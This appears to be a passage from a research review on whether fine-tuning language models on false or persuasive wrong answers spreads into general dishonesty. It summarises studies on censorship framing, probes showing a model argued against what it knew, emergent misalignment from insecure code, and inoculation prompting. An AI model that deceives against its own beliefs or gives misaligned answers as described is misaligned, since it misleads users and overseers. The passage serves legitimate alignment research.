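The main test had 90 questions, unrelated to blogs, on topics that the Chinese government censors. A judge model scored how far each answer adopted the Communist Party's framing, avoided the question, covered the facts and acknowledged the documented record. The researchers also used tests of false premises, common misconceptions, social bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure (MASK) and behaviour in simulated tasks.

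Training on true and false answers usually had nearly identical effects. On the censorship questions, the two matched on party framing and avoidance. Four versions of the training lowered party framing by about 14 points, whether the answers were true or false. Without the true sets for comparison, this drop could have looked like evidence that false reasoning made the model more honest. Africa and Pfau found similar results with Gemma 3 27B, and when they used reinforcement learning or trained on preferences between matched pairs.

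### Persuasive answers that the model may have known were false

A wrong guess about a blogger is a lie only if the model doesn't believe it, so Africa and Pfau looked for false answers that conflicted with what the model knew. They sampled 16 answers per post and had a judge rate how persuasive each argument was, regardless of whether its conclusion was correct. This left 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender.

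A probe on the model's activity just before it began to reason recovered the author's true gender in about 25 of the 34 cases (74%), although every written answer was wrong. With only 34 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 85%.

The probe is also limited evidence that the model lied. The researchers trained the probe on the authors' true genders, so it shows that the information was present in the model's activity, but the model might not have been able to use that information when it answered.

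Training on these answers had a slightly stronger but still weak effect on unrelated behaviour. It was the only kind of training that increased party framing on the censorship questions. It did not change results on MASK, the more direct test of lying. Africa and Pfau did not run all their other tests on this version.

They acknowledge that they studied only one kind of question and that their training may have been too limited and short-term to produce general dishonesty. The model may also have learned to withhold such information during its original training, which would leave little room for change. They suggest that general deception may require a model to have a stable role, keep private information over time and repeatedly succeed at concealing it.

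The amount of data may matter too. The filtered false set had at most about 116 examples, and the persuasive set had 34. That was enough to change the model's answers about censorship, but perhaps not its honesty.

### Narrow training that did spread

Other experiments found the broad change that Africa and Pfau did not. In 2025, Betley and others trained models to give users insecure code without being asked for it and without any warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained only code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a set of open questions were misaligned, and about 65% were when the prompts resembled the coding data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the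 effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Betley and others also trained models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The broad misalignment did not appear. The researchers proposed that a benign request explains the bad code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

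Training on wrong answers about mathematics and medicine is closer to what Africa and Pfau studied than training on insecure code, which isn't a false claim with an argument attached. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports training Llama-3.1-8B on all three. Each subject had a correct version, one with subtle errors and one with severe errors. The table shows the percentage of responses on DeceptionBench that were deceptive, meaning that they contradicted the model's beliefs. The model scored 26.9% before this training.

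| Training data | Correct | Subtle errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medicine | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

Errors raised the rate in every row, but severe errors did not always raise it more than subtle ones. Subtle errors did more harm than severe ones in code, but almost no harm in mathematics. The percentages suggest that the test has fewer than 200 questions, so a gap of seven points represents only about a dozen answers. The severe medical errors provide the best evidence.

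On MASK, the drops were larger. In tasks that asked the model to provide facts, its honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 when mathematical errors replaced correct answers, and from 55.1 to 38.0 when medical errors did. However, mathematical errors raised the honesty score on tasks that involved spreading disinformation.

Hu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data. When 1% of the answers were wrong, honesty fell by about 25% in Qwen2.5-7B compared with the original model, and by about 8% in Llama. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that both severe and subtle errors increased dishonesty, even when they made up only 1–5% of the data. It covers the same three subjects as Hu and colleagues' study, so it may not be independent evidence.

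### Does the stated reason explain the difference?

The benign-reason control suggests an explanation for the conflicting results. Africa and Pfau asked their model to commit to an answer even if it was uncertain. Unlike wrong medical advice, a wrong answer to that request looks like an honest guess, so training on it would not teach the model that it is a deceiver.

But later work suggests that the reason doesn't have to be benign. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an added instruction, then removed the instruction for testing. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, while a similarly worded one that did not mention errors failed. The models still wrote insecure code during testing, so the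 instructions that worked had only limited the spread of the behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues think such instructions work by making the behaviour less surprising. If the instruction already accounts for the bad code, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. On this view, asking for insecure code for a security class worked because it made the insecure code expected, not because the purpose was innocent.

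Africa and Pfau tested whether the framing of the training prompt matters. In one version, they described the model as an expert who infers facts about authors. In another, they instructed it to play a deceiver who knows the author's gender and must argue convincingly for the wrong one. The direction of the effects was inconsistent.

This test can't settle which explanation is right, because both effects could have been at work and partly cancelled out. If a model becomes dishonest by learning that it intends to deceive, the deceiver prompt should make the dishonesty spread. If it becomes dishonest when bad behaviour is unexpected, the same prompt should contain the dishonesty, much as "malicious, evil assistant" did. There was also so little spread to begin with that there was little for either prompt to change.

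The experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much as the reason, including whether the model wrote its own training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. On open questions under the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's. Africa and Pfau mainly used the model's own reasoning, which may have weakened the effect.

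Dubiński and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false trivia answers from a model that first reasoned about its instruction to answer incorrectly. This reasoning explained why the answer was false instead of defending it as true. Misalignment under the same instruction was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. An earlier set of answers generated without reasoning had led to 18.4% misalignment, so most of the improvement did not require including the reasoning in the training data.

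Another difference is that bad medical advice can injure someone, while a wrong guess about a blogger usually can't. But data doesn't have to be harmful to cause some misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

A benign reason may also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing, compared with almost none for a model trained on secure code. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. Africa and Pfau deliberately chose tests unlike the blog task, so they could have missed dishonesty that appears only when a prompt resembles the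 training data.
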